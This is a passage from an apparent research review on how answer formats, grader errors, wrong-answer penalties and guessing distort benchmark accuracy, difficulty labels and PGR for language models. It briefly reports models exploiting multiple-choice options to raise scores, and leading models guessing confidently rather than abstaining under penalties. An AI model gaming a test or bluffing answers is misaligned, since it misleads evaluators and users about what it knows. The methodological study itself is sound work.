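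Accuracy is also lower on problems harder than those in training, and on the puzzles, part of this fall could come from exact match. If a model had an independent 95% chance of being right about each person, it would solve 80% of puzzles with three to six people and 65% of those with seven to ten. The effect of exact match is probably smaller than this, because one wrong assumption tends to produce several wrong roles. On one type of arithmetic problem, the answer never gets longer, but after reinforcement learning on problems in random order, the smallest Qwen3 model still fell from 98% on one-step problems to 28% on problems with 11 or more steps. Longer answers therefore cannot be the only cause of the decline.

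Formatting errors can also create a false gap. Before training, nearly all responses had the required format, except those from the smallest Llama model. After one kind of reinforcement learning on the arithmetic problems, models followed the format less often on harder problems, but their accuracy remained high. This could happen because the accuracy grader looks for an answer even in a badly formatted response. A strict grader would mark those responses wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on all problems, but uses the correct format on every easy problem and only 80% of hard ones. If its formatting errors are unrelated to its mistakes, a strict grader would give it 90% on easy problems and 72% on hard ones.

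### Correct answers that checkers reject

A program usually grades free-response mathematics by comparing the final answer with the reference. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *TinyV* (2025) lists rejected answers that differ from the reference only in spacing, as in "f(x)=2x" for "f(x) = 2 x", or in writing ∞ for +∞.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in the *TinyV* audit were correct. The share of all correct answers that the checker rejected is a different figure, because it also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted. Suppose a checker grades 1,000 answers and accepts only correct ones. If it rejects 400, and 38.5% of those are correct, it has rejected about 20% of all correct answers. If it rejects 100 and the same percentage are correct,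 it has rejected about 4%.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the acceptance rate directly. They ran three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and used GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on a sample. The table gives the share of correct answers that each checker accepted.

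| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| DeepscaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

If a model really solved 80% of the problems in both MATH and Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face checker would score it at 76% and 70%. The Verl checker, which mostly compares strings of characters, would score it at 74% and 62%, an 11-point gap even though the model solved the same share of each set.

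These figures compare datasets, which differ in more than difficulty. Acceptance was lowest on the general science questions, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the varied answer formats of these questions. Unusual answers may therefore be the main cause, and hard problems may be affected only because they tend to have such answers. One rejected answer was 45° where the reference had π/4, a mismatch that has little to do with difficulty. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that the Hugging Face checker can also misjudge problems with multiple answers. Multi-part items could then lose marks both because every part has to be right and because the checker may misjudge a correct list.

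Scoring can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers that are off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, which would favour hard items if their answers were larger. Programming benchmarks grade a program by running tests, and a wrong program can pass if there are too few tests.

#### Language models as checkers

A language model can recognise more ways of writing an answer than a set of rules can, but it makes different mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared the two on 500 MATH problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers, including 0.028672 for 448/15625, and wrongly accepted none. The language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The rule-based checker's errors lower the measured score by 10.4 points and the language model's raise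 it by a net 17.4, so the choice of checker alone could change the score by almost 28 points.

The clearest evidence that graders reject more correct answers as difficulty rises comes from language models that judge answers without seeing a reference. *Variation in Verification* (2025) divided problems into four equal groups by difficulty. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest group and 49.0% in the hardest. If a model solved 60% of the problems in both groups, these rejections alone would leave it with scores of about 60% and 31%. One cause is that the verifier works out its own answer for comparison and makes more mistakes on hard problems. Such mistakes were involved in 39.1% of its rejections of correct answers to hard problems.

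A checker that has the reference answer avoids this error, so the result does not carry over directly to ordinary benchmark grading. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a grader with the reference accepted all 48 correct answers in a set of 114 constructed cases based on MATH problems. That sample is too small to rule out a rejection rate of about 6%. Most of the 48 were also exact copies of the reference, and a model's own answers may be harder to recognise.

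#### Effects on training comparisons

If a checker rejects the same share of every model's correct answers, PGR does not change. Sun and colleagues compare easy-trained and fully trained models on the same 500 problems. Such a checker would slightly shrink the difference between the models' scores but could not reverse it.

The rejection rate can depend on the model, though, and not always in the same direction. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger mathematical models, partly because only those models solved the problems with complicated answers. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found roughly the opposite. Exact match missed about 47% of the responses that reviewers finally accepted, and the review generally raised weaker models' scores by a larger percentage.

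Suppose a weak supervisor, a student and a strong ceiling model correctly answer 40%, 60% and 80% of the items, so the true PGR is 0.50. If a checker accepts 98% of the supervisor's correct answers and 92% of the other two models', the measured PGR is 0.47. If it accepts 45% of the supervisor's and 60% of the other two models', as might happen in a task like the riddles, the measured PGR is 0.60.

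### Penalties for wrong answers

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards models for confident guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of binary grading.

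Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. The examiner's correction for guessing follows the same rule with the threshold at the chance baseline.

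If a model answers every item, a penalty of λ per wrong answer turns accuracy *a* into (1 + λ)a − λ. This leaves PGR unchanged and multiplies the accuracy gap by 1 + λ. These results may not hold if the model can abstain, because a model that declines to answer when unsure will do so mostly on hard items.

The table compares two versions of a model with the same ability. The first answers everything and is right on 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. The second abstains on 10% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, choosing items it would probably have got wrong. It is right on 88% of the easy items and wrong on 2%, and right on 35% of the hard items and wrong on 5%.

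| Scoring rule | Always answers (easy, hard) | Gap | Sometimes abstains (easy, hard) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 90%, 50% | 40 points | 88%, 35% | 53 points |
| Wrong answers cost 1 point | 80%, 0% | 80 points | 86%, 30% | 56 points |
| Abstaining earns half a point | 90%, 50% | 40 points | 93%, 65% | 28 points |
| Accuracy on answered items only | 90%, 50% | 40 points | 98%, 88% | 10 points |

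Abstaining widens the gap under ordinary accuracy but narrows it under the other three rules. The penalty and half-point credit rules differ only in scale, since adding 1 to a penalty score and halving the result gives the credit score. They always rank models in the same order and give the same PGR, but the gaps are twice as large under the penalty. Accuracy on answered items gives the smallest gap because it leaves out most hard items, including nearly all those the model would have got wrong.

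#### Models trained to abstain

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) shows this pattern in a real model. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on knights-and-knaves puzzles with five to seven people, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They divided the puzzles into easy and hard by logical complexity.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and was wrong on 10–20% of puzzles, which suggests an accuracy gap of roughly 10 points or less. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and was wrong on less than 2%. Its accuracy was therefore at most about 90% on easy puzzles and 40% on hard ones, a gap of around 50 points. Much of this gap reflects caution rather than inability. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the same model again each time it abstained, its overall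 accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

The effect was weaker on levels 4 and 5 of MATH, with a larger model. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised accuracy on answered problems from 88.6% to 95.8%. The model also abstained on about a third of the problems, so the share of all problems it got right fell to about 63%. On ordinary accuracy, the more cautious model would score 26 points lower.

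Abstention can distort PGR in the same way. Suppose the weak supervisor, student and strong ceiling would score 50%, 65% and 80% if they answered every item, which gives a PGR of 0.50. If only the student abstains, skipping 20% of the items when it would have got half of them right, its accuracy falls to 55% and PGR falls to 0.17. Giving half a point for each abstention would bring its score back to 65% and PGR back to 0.50.

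So far, these problems mostly concern models that researchers have trained to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models typically still abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. *CulturalRiddles* asked models, including Claude Opus 4.7, to admit when they didn't know, and none did so more than 3.81% of the time. For models like these, a penalty would mainly widen the accuracy gap and leave PGR almost unchanged.

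## Do two formats measure the same ability once guessing is removed?

They usually do not. When researchers give language models the same questions with and without answer options, correcting for chance typically closes only part of the gap between the two scores. On some tests, the options lower the score instead of raising it. The two formats can also rank models differently, and in one experiment they supported opposite conclusions about what makes a question hard.

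### How researchers convert questions

A fair comparison needs the same questions in both formats. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models scored 87.5% on true/false questions and about 94.5% on multiple-choice questions with one right answer, although true/false questions are easier to guess. But each format had its own 32 questions, so the true/false ones may have been harder.

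Converting a free-response question to multiple choice requires wrong options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* describes how Ziyin Zhang and colleagues converted GSM8K and MATH in 2024, taking the wrong options from the mistakes of 60 open-source models. In the same year, MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's questions from four options to ten and removed questions that most models found easy, so its lower scores do not isolate the effect of the extra options.

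Converting multiple-choice questions to free response means deleting the options, which leaves some questions unanswerable ("Which of the following is true?"). For this reason, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* keeps only 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, two people checked all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept the 126 that were specific enough and had only one right answer. On MMLU-Pro, the same kind of filtering removed many questions on law, history and psychology. The comparisons below therefore cover only questions that work in both formats, and these questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

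### What remains after correcting for chance

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores in two formats on 670 calculation problems about the atmosphere. In one format, the model chose from four options. In the other, it saw no options and had to write a program that computed the answer. The table uses the paper's most lenient grading, which accepts a computed answer within 20% of the reference. For the last three models, the multiple-choice scores come from the benchmark's original publication.

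| Model | Four options | After correction | Computed answer | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 points |

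The correction removes only 2 points from Gemini's score because it treats few wrong answers as a sign of few guesses. If Gemini chose the right option on every problem it could compute, it also chose the right option on about 86% of the problems it could not compute. This effective guessing rate is far above 25%.

Faulty answer keys account for part of the difference. Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Removing those templates raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points and the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, which left a corrected difference of 12 to 27 points. A model can pick the option that the key wrongly marks as correct, but it is unlikely to compute that value.

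The models' responses suggest another cause. A model often computed the same wrong value in both formats, but in multiple choice it then picked the nearest option. The nearest option is not always correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* gives the example of a question about the total entropy change when a gas expands, where the correct answer is 0. Gemma 3 27B calculated about 2.88 J/K in both formats and chose 3.2 in multiple choice.

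Writing a program is also an extra task. Ran and colleagues compared program writing with prose reasoning on their own benchmark, and for models that can code, the scores differed by no more than about 3 points. For the weakest models, the difference in the table may overstate the effect of the answer options.

Which model scores higher also depends on the format. DeepSeek-V4-flash scores 8 points higher than GPT-5.5 in multiple choice and 7 points lower when both have to compute the answer. Correcting for chance does not change the order in either format.

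*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* measures the difference with a formula that it calls exploitation. With *m* options,

exploitation = (multiple-choice accuracy − 1/m) − free-response accuracy × (1 − 1/m)

This quantity is zero if the know-or-guess model is right and the free-response score equals the knowledge rate. It equals the remaining difference in the table multiplied by 1 − 1/*m*, so Gemini's 30.8 points become 23.1. Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, the large models gained most from the options when they could reason after seeing them. When a model had to reason before seeing the options and then pick one without further reasoning, multiple choice remained a good guide to free response. Two multiple-choice tests with identical questions and options can therefore differ in how much using the options raises the score.

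The difference that remains after correcting for guessing can be smaller. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asks six models about the day's news. With five options, they were right 86.9% of the time, or 83.6% after correction. In free response they scored 70–71%, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. The corrected multiple-choice score was still about 13 points higher, but the six models ranked in the same order in both formats.

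Two formats can also produce similar average scores but disagree about individual questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* tests a small Qwen model on the hardest level of MATH, where it got about 52% of the free-response questions right. It scored about 50% when it had to judge each option separately as true or false and got credit only if every judgement was right. Yet the agreement between these separate judgements and a rule-based check of the free-response answers was only 0.43, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For ordinary multiple choice, agreement with the rule-based check was 0.26.

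### When options make questions harder

The know-or-guess model assumes that a model that can produce an answer will also recognise it in a list. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, contradicts this assumption. It compares the two formats for each question-model pair, excluding the 39% in which the open-ended answer was only partly right.

| | Right in multiple choice | Wrong in multiple choice |
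|---|---|---|
| Right in open-ended form | 21% | 6% |
| Wrong in open-ended form | 19% | 15% |

The model chose the right option in 56% of cases where its open-ended answer was wrong, and a wrong option in 22% of cases where its open-ended answer was right. On one question about the gist of a recording, all five models answered correctly without seeing the options, but four of them then chose a more dramatic option. Correcting for chance can only lower an imperfect multiple-choice score, so it adds to the error when a model can give the right answer but chooses a wrong option.

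The arrangement of the options can matter as much as their content. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model judging how urgently patients needed care scored 71.7% in free text but 55.0% with four options, because it kept choosing B when the answer was C. Shuffling which letter went with which level of urgency raised its multiple-choice score to 69.8%. Correcting the original score for chance would have lowered it to 40% and made the model look much worse at triage than it was.

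*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) suggests that which format gives higher scores depends on the subject. Its five models scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU with answer options than without, but they did better in open-ended form on tests of social bias and sycophancy. On the sycophancy test, the advantage of the open-ended form ranged from 3 points for GPT-5.2 to 33 for Claude Opus. A language model graded the open-ended answers, so some of the difference could come from the grading.

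The correction works in some cases. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), Song, Chakraborty and colleagues gave five models 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K in three formats. The multiple-choice version had five options, the last of which was "Something else". The table shows the results when the right number was always among the other four. The true/false scores are averaged over equal numbers of true and false items.

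| Model | Short answer | Five options (corrected) | True/false (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.3% (89.2%) | 95.2% (90.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 83.7% (79.6%) | 86.2% (72.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 77.3% (71.7%) | 80.0% (60.0%) |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7% | 67.3% (59.2%) | 54.2% (8.3%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0% | 10.7% (−11.7%) | 42.3% (−15.3%) |

For the first four models, the corrected five-option score is within 4 points of the short-answer score. The know-or-guess model may suit these problems because a solver tends either to reach the right number or not, and because two of the wrong options were within 20% of the right one, so picking the nearest option is risky. The correction fails for true/false questions, except with GPT-4o. It also fails for the smallest model, which reasoned correctly on 46% of the multiple-choice problems but chose the right option on only 11%.

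The result also depends on whether the list includes the right number. When Song and colleagues removed it, so that "Something else" became the right choice, GPT-4o's score rose to 97.7% and GPT-3.5's fell to 16.7%.

### Does the difference grow with difficulty?

Under the know-or-guess model, the raw score difference between the two formats grows as questions get harder, but correcting for guessing should reduce it to zero at every level of difficulty.

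Published conversions mostly report one score difference for each model or benchmark, so they give only indirect evidence about difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by over 20% when the options were removed, and the best models reached about 60% without them. Uniform guessing would raise a score of 60% to only 70%, so it cannot explain the whole fall on these hard questions. But without a matching figure for easy questions, this result does not show that the unexplained part grows with difficulty.

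Comparing weak and strong models gives mixed results. In the study of news questions, the raw difference was 22 points for the weakest model and 11 to 13 for the two models with the smallest drops, as expected if models were guessing. On the atmospheric problems, the corrected difference was larger for Gemini and DeepSeek-V4-flash than for the two weakest models. To use the options well, a model must be able to get close to the answer or rule out alternatives. The benefit could therefore be greatest on questions of medium difficulty and shrink on questions that are far too hard.

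Song and colleagues also tested the five models on 300 deduction problems. All five got fewer short answers right in deduction than in arithmetic. The accuracy gap between the two subjects changed with the answer format, even after correction for chance.

| Model | Gap in short answers | Gap with five options, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27 points | 57 points |
| Gemma 7B | 22 points | 22 points |
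| Llama 3 8B | 22 points | 10 points |

GPT-3.5 and Llama have similar gaps on deduction in short answers, but GPT-3.5's gap is much larger in multiple choice. The difference comes from how GPT-3.5 chooses an option rather than from weaker deduction. People who checked its written reasoning found it correct on 61% of the multiple-choice deduction problems, compared with 53% in short answers, but GPT-3.5 chose the right option on only 38% of the multiple-choice problems.

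### An experiment in which format reversed the conclusion

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) studies systems that save a language model's processed version of a text so that the model need not reread the text for every question. In an appendix, Shepard tests how much the results depend on how the questions are asked.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The texts were made up of short records about invented people, projects and places. A single-hop question asks for a fact from one paragraph. A two-hop question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, for example by finding who runs a project and then where that person works.

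Shepard also varied the distractors. Some were facts of the same type as the answer, about people or things easily confused with the right ones. Others were of the same type but about clearly different people or things, and a third group was unrelated to the question. Questions with the first two kinds of distractor were about equally hard. Questions with unrelated distractors were 18 to 47 points easier, which is the penalty for confusable distractors.

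Shepard tested whether the penalty was larger for two-hop questions, and decided in advance that a difference of 10 points would count. The comparison pooled all five text lengths so that nobody could pick a favourable one afterwards.

| Answer format | Two-hop penalty minus single-hop penalty | Above the 10-point threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | +14.13 points | Yes |
| Free response | −5.01 points | No |

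Similar distractors appear especially harmful on two-step questions when the format is multiple choice, but with free response there is no such effect, or a small one in the other direction. The reversal may be noise, since differences of 3.83 and 5.52 points between the first two groups of distractors were not statistically significant. Shepard reports both results and does not choose between them.

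Correcting for chance increases the disagreement. With four options per question, the multiple-choice figure rises from 14.13 to 18.8 points, while the free-response figure stays at −5.01.

One possible explanation is that unrelated options are easy to rule out. Suppose the model knows the answers to 70% of the single-hop questions and 50% of the two-hop questions (invented numbers). On the rest, it chooses correctly 95% of the time if the wrong options are unrelated and 25% of the time if they are confusable. The penalty for confusable options is then 0.30 × 70 = 21 points for single-hop questions and 0.50 × 70 = 35 points for two-hop questions. The penalty is 14 points larger for two-hop questions only because the model guesses more often on them. This difference would disappear in free response, where there are no options to rule out.

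Shepard also collected answers differently in the two formats. In free response, the model wrote out its answer. In multiple choice, it wrote nothing, and Shepard took the option whose words had the highest average probability under the model. The reversal could come from this difference, from the options, or from both. In a related check, changing the answer format moved accuracy by 64 points.

### Why equal chance baselines do not make formats equal

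A yes/no question and a choice between two answers both have a chance baseline of 50%, but the choice is easier for a model of a given ability. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, explains why.

Suppose a model internally scores each candidate answer for plausibility. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores are noisy, so some wrong answers score higher than some right ones. The theory measures ability by *d′* ("d-prime"), which is the average score of right answers minus that of wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At a *d′* of 0, the model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

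In a yes/no question, the model sees one candidate and says "yes" if its plausibility is above some threshold. The best threshold is halfway between the two averages if right and wrong candidates are equally common, so each average is *d′*/2 from the threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers,

yes/no accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

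In a choice between two answers, the model sees a right and a wrong candidate together and picks the more plausible one. The average difference between them is *d′*. Both impressions are noisy, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times as large, and

two-way accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

Accuracy is higher in the two-way choice because *d′*/√2 is larger than *d′*/2. With four options, the right answer has to seem more plausible than all three wrong ones. The table compares the formats for a weak supervisor with a *d′* of 0.5, a student with 1.5 and a strong ceiling with 2.5. These values are invented, and they put the student halfway between the other two on the *d′* scale.

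| Format | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 59.9% | 77.3% | 89.4% | 0.59 |
| Two-way choice | 63.8% | 85.6% | 96.1% | 0.67 |
| Four-way choice | 39.3% | 70.2% | 90.6% | 0.60 |

The student's PGR is 0.59 with yes/no questions and 0.67 with two-way choices, although the three models are the same. Correcting for chance changes neither figure, and the student's corrected scores still differ, at 55%, 71% and 60%. In the know-or-guess model, changing the format rescales accuracy by an affine function, which does not affect PGR. Here the change is nonlinear, so PGR can differ between formats. Burns and colleagues changed the task in this way, as well as the baseline, when they split multiple-choice questions into yes/no items.

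The same issue arises when studies report different measures of the same yes/no answers. Researchers can count right answers at one threshold, or they can plot a ROC curve, which shows the share of right candidates the model accepts against the share of wrong candidates it accepts at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right candidate seems more plausible to the model than a randomly chosen wrong one, which equals its accuracy in a two-way choice. In the example, the PGR would be 0.67 if a study used the area under the curve and 0.59 if it used yes/no accuracy.

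Yes/no accuracy also falls if the threshold is in the wrong place. In the arithmetic test by Song and colleagues, Gemma was right on 98.3% of the items where the answer was "true" and 10.0% of those where it was "false", because it nearly always said "true". Its average was close to chance, at 54.2%, but it said "true" somewhat more often when that was correct, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.85. The same *d′* would give 66% with the threshold in the middle, and 73% in a two-way choice. These figures are approximate because they assume normal noise and depend on a rate very close to 100%.

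### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Claims about difficulty often describe an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, as when training helps more on hard items than on easy ones. In 1978, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus pointed out in *On Interpretation of Interactions* that many such findings depend on the scale of measurement.

Suppose training raises *d′* by 1 on both groups of items, from 0.5 to 1.5 on the hard ones and from 1.5 to 2.5 on the easy ones. There is no interaction on this scale. But yes/no accuracy rises by 17 percentage points on the hard items and 12 on the easy ones, and accuracy in a two-way choice rises by 22 and 11. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that training helps more on hard items than on easy ones, and twice as much if the test used the two-way choice.

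Accuracy and *d′* are both legitimate measures here. Accuracy is the right one for finding how many more questions a model will get right in a given format. But using the interaction as evidence about ability is a problem, because researchers seldom know how ability translates into a score.

A monotone rescaling keeps scores in the same order but can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. An interaction that disappears under some monotone rescaling is called removable. Suppose method A scores 80% on easy items and 50% on hard ones, while method B scores 70% and 30%. A's advantage is 10 points on the easy items and 20 on the hard ones. This interaction is removable because A is ahead on both groups, so a monotone rescaling could make the two advantages equal.

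If the curves cross, no monotone rescaling of the scores can remove the interaction. Suppose A scores 80% on easy items and 40% on hard ones, and B scores 70% and 50%. After any such rescaling, A is still ahead on the easy items and B on the hard ones. The crossing is only good evidence of an interaction if it is larger than the noise in the scores.

If model A does better on the easy items and model B does better on the hard ones, a single order-preserving rescaling of all the scores cannot change that. The result also holds when the easy and hard items have different answer formats, as long as each format preserves the order of the two models. It is less certain which group of items is easier, because two formats amount to two different rescalings, which can make either group look easier.

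PGR is partly protected in the same way. A monotone rescaling leaves a PGR of 0 or 1 unchanged and cannot move a PGR across either value. It can change values in between, so it could remove the difference between a PGR of 0.6 on easy items and 0.4 on hard ones.

A change of scale may also remove Shepard's reversal. Suppose that in one format, confusable distractors lower accuracy from 95% to 75% on single-hop questions and from 75% to 40% on two-hop questions, so the penalty is 15 points larger for two-hop questions. If another format raised each of these proportions to the fifth power, as exact match does for answers with five independent parts, the scores would fall from 77% to 24% and from 24% to 1%. The penalty would then be 31 points smaller for two-hop questions, although the order of the four scores would be unchanged. To test whether difficulty really differs between the two formats,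 researchers would need to compare the order of the four accuracies behind each contrast. A change of scale could explain the reversal if the order is the same in both formats, but no single change of scale could explain it if the order differs by more than the noise.

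## Can the answer format get into the difficulty labels themselves?

Answer format can affect the difficulty labels. Researchers often call an item easy or hard according to how many people or language models answer it correctly. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so an item with few options can be labelled easy because of its format. Format can also affect the labels when researchers measure difficulty by answer length, or when they score a different task from the one the label describes. As before, numbers without a source are invented.

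### Labels based on success rates

The simplest difficulty label is the share of test-takers who fail an item. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave mathematics problems to eight language models and used the share of wrong answers as the difficulty of each problem. Under the know-or-guess model, the expected label is

share of wrong answers = (1 − c)(1 − k)

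where *k* is now the share of models that know the answer to that item. If no model knows it, the expected label is 1 in free response, 0.75 with four options and 0.5 with two. A two-option item that no model can solve therefore looks as hard as a free-response item that half of them can solve.

If every item has the same number of options, guessing shrinks all the expected labels by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. But with only eight models, luck can change the order. Bao and colleagues print a five-option problem with a difficulty of 0.75, which means six of the eight models failed. If all eight had guessed uniformly, at least two would have been right about half the time, so a problem that no model can solve could easily get a label that low. Qwen3-8B answered the problem correctly, but it chose the right option only twice when the researchers presented the problem in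 seven other ways with the same meaning.

Replacing right-or-wrong scores with probabilities removes the luck of guessing but not the chance baseline. One of the difficulty measures in Hase and colleagues averages the probability that several models of about seven billion parameters assign to the correct answer. A model with no relevant knowledge that spreads its probability evenly assigns 25% to the correct answer when there are four options and 50% when there are two.

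Human success rates on multiple-choice problems also have a floor set by guessing. In the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), contestants choose among five answers. Suppose researchers use pass rates from such a contest to sort free-response versions of the problems by difficulty. If contestants guess uniformly when they don't know the answer, a pass rate of 40% means that 25% could solve the problem, and a pass rate of 20% may mean that nobody could.

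The order of the problems is still right if all the pass rates come from five-option contests, but it can be wrong if some come from a contest like the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A pass rate of 30% would mean that 30% of contestants could solve the AIME problem but only 12.5% could solve the AMC problem, so two problems with the same label would differ in difficulty. The contestants also differ, because students have to qualify for the AIME.

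A 20% baseline could overcorrect the AMC pass rates for guessing. The senior AMC contests award 6 points for a right answer and 1.5 for a blank, while a blind guess earns 1.2 points on average. Contestants who know this will leave some items blank instead of guessing.

Bao and colleagues compared their model-based difficulty labels with human-derived ones on two collections of competition problems, AMC and HARP. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.535 for AMC and 0.354 for HARP. Lucky guesses could lower these correlations, but so could differences in which problems models and people find hard.

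### Item response theory with and without guessing

Kordi and colleagues use the simplest form of item response theory (IRT), the one-parameter version or Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Ability θ and difficulty β are both measured in logits. Raising a model's ability by one logit multiplies its odds of answering an item correctly by about 2.7.

The three-parameter version adds a guessing floor, *c*, and a discrimination parameter, *a*, which describes how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones:

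P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − β))

When *a* is 1 and *c* is 1/*m*, this is the know-or-guess model, in which the one-parameter formula gives the probability of knowing the answer.

Suppose an item's difficulty equals a model's ability, so that without guessing the model has a 50% chance of being right. With four options, guessing raises this to 62.5%. The one-parameter item response model has no term for guessing, so a researcher who fits it attributes the whole 62.5% to ability and estimates the item to be ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.51 logits easier than it is. With two options, the chance of a correct answer is 75% and the error is ln(3) = 1.10 logits.

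The error grows as items get harder for the model.

| True difficulty of the item | Looks easier by (four options) | Looks easier by (two options) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 logits below the model's ability | 0.32 logits | 0.76 logits |
| Equal to the model's ability | 0.51 logits | 1.10 logits |
| 2 logits above | 1.33 logits | 2.24 logits |
| 4 logits above | 2.97 logits | 4.04 logits |

In the one-parameter version, an item's difficulty equals the model's ability when the model's success rate is 50%, and is lower when the success rate is higher. A model that guesses uniformly on a two-option item is right 50% of the time, so the item's estimated difficulty can't exceed that model's ability, however hard the item really is. On a four-option item, guessing is right 25% of the time, which puts the limit 1.10 logits above the model's ability.

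A real analysis combines many models. Suppose researchers have used free-response items to establish that three models have abilities of −2, 0 and 2. A new item has a difficulty of 2. In free response, the models would get it right 2%, 12% and 50% of the time. With two options, these rates would rise to 51%, 56% and 75%, and the one-parameter version would fit them best with a difficulty of about −0.7. The item would then rank as easier than a free-response item with a difficulty of 0.

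Estimating the guessing floor from the data can avoid this error, but the floor can be hard to separate from the item's difficulty. If a model of ability 0 gets an item right 80% of the time, the item may have a difficulty of −1.39 and no guessing, or a difficulty of 0.69 and a guessing floor of 70%. Results from very weak models can separate the two explanations, because these models would still get the item right about 70% of the time if the floor were real. Without them, the item may be estimated as easy in one fit and as hard but easy to guess in another.

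### Do items with more options look harder?

The most direct evidence comes from *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026), which looked for properties that make items hard for language models. One of its datasets has 1,396 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. The researchers estimated the items' difficulty by fitting a one-parameter IRT model, which ignores guessing, to the answers of 3,811 models. A language model then compared hard and easy items and proposed properties that might explain the difference, and another language model judged which items had each property.

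About 29% of the 280 test items had many plausible alternatives among their answer choices. These items were harder by 0.645 logits (95% interval 0.336 to 0.953).

Guessing alone could produce a difference of this size. The dataset includes logic puzzles about ordering three, five or seven objects, and each puzzle has as many answer options as objects. If a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, ignoring guessing makes a three-option item look 0.69 logits easier and a seven-option item 0.29 logits easier, a difference of 0.41 logits. If the items are 2 logits harder than the model's ability, the difference is 0.77 logits.

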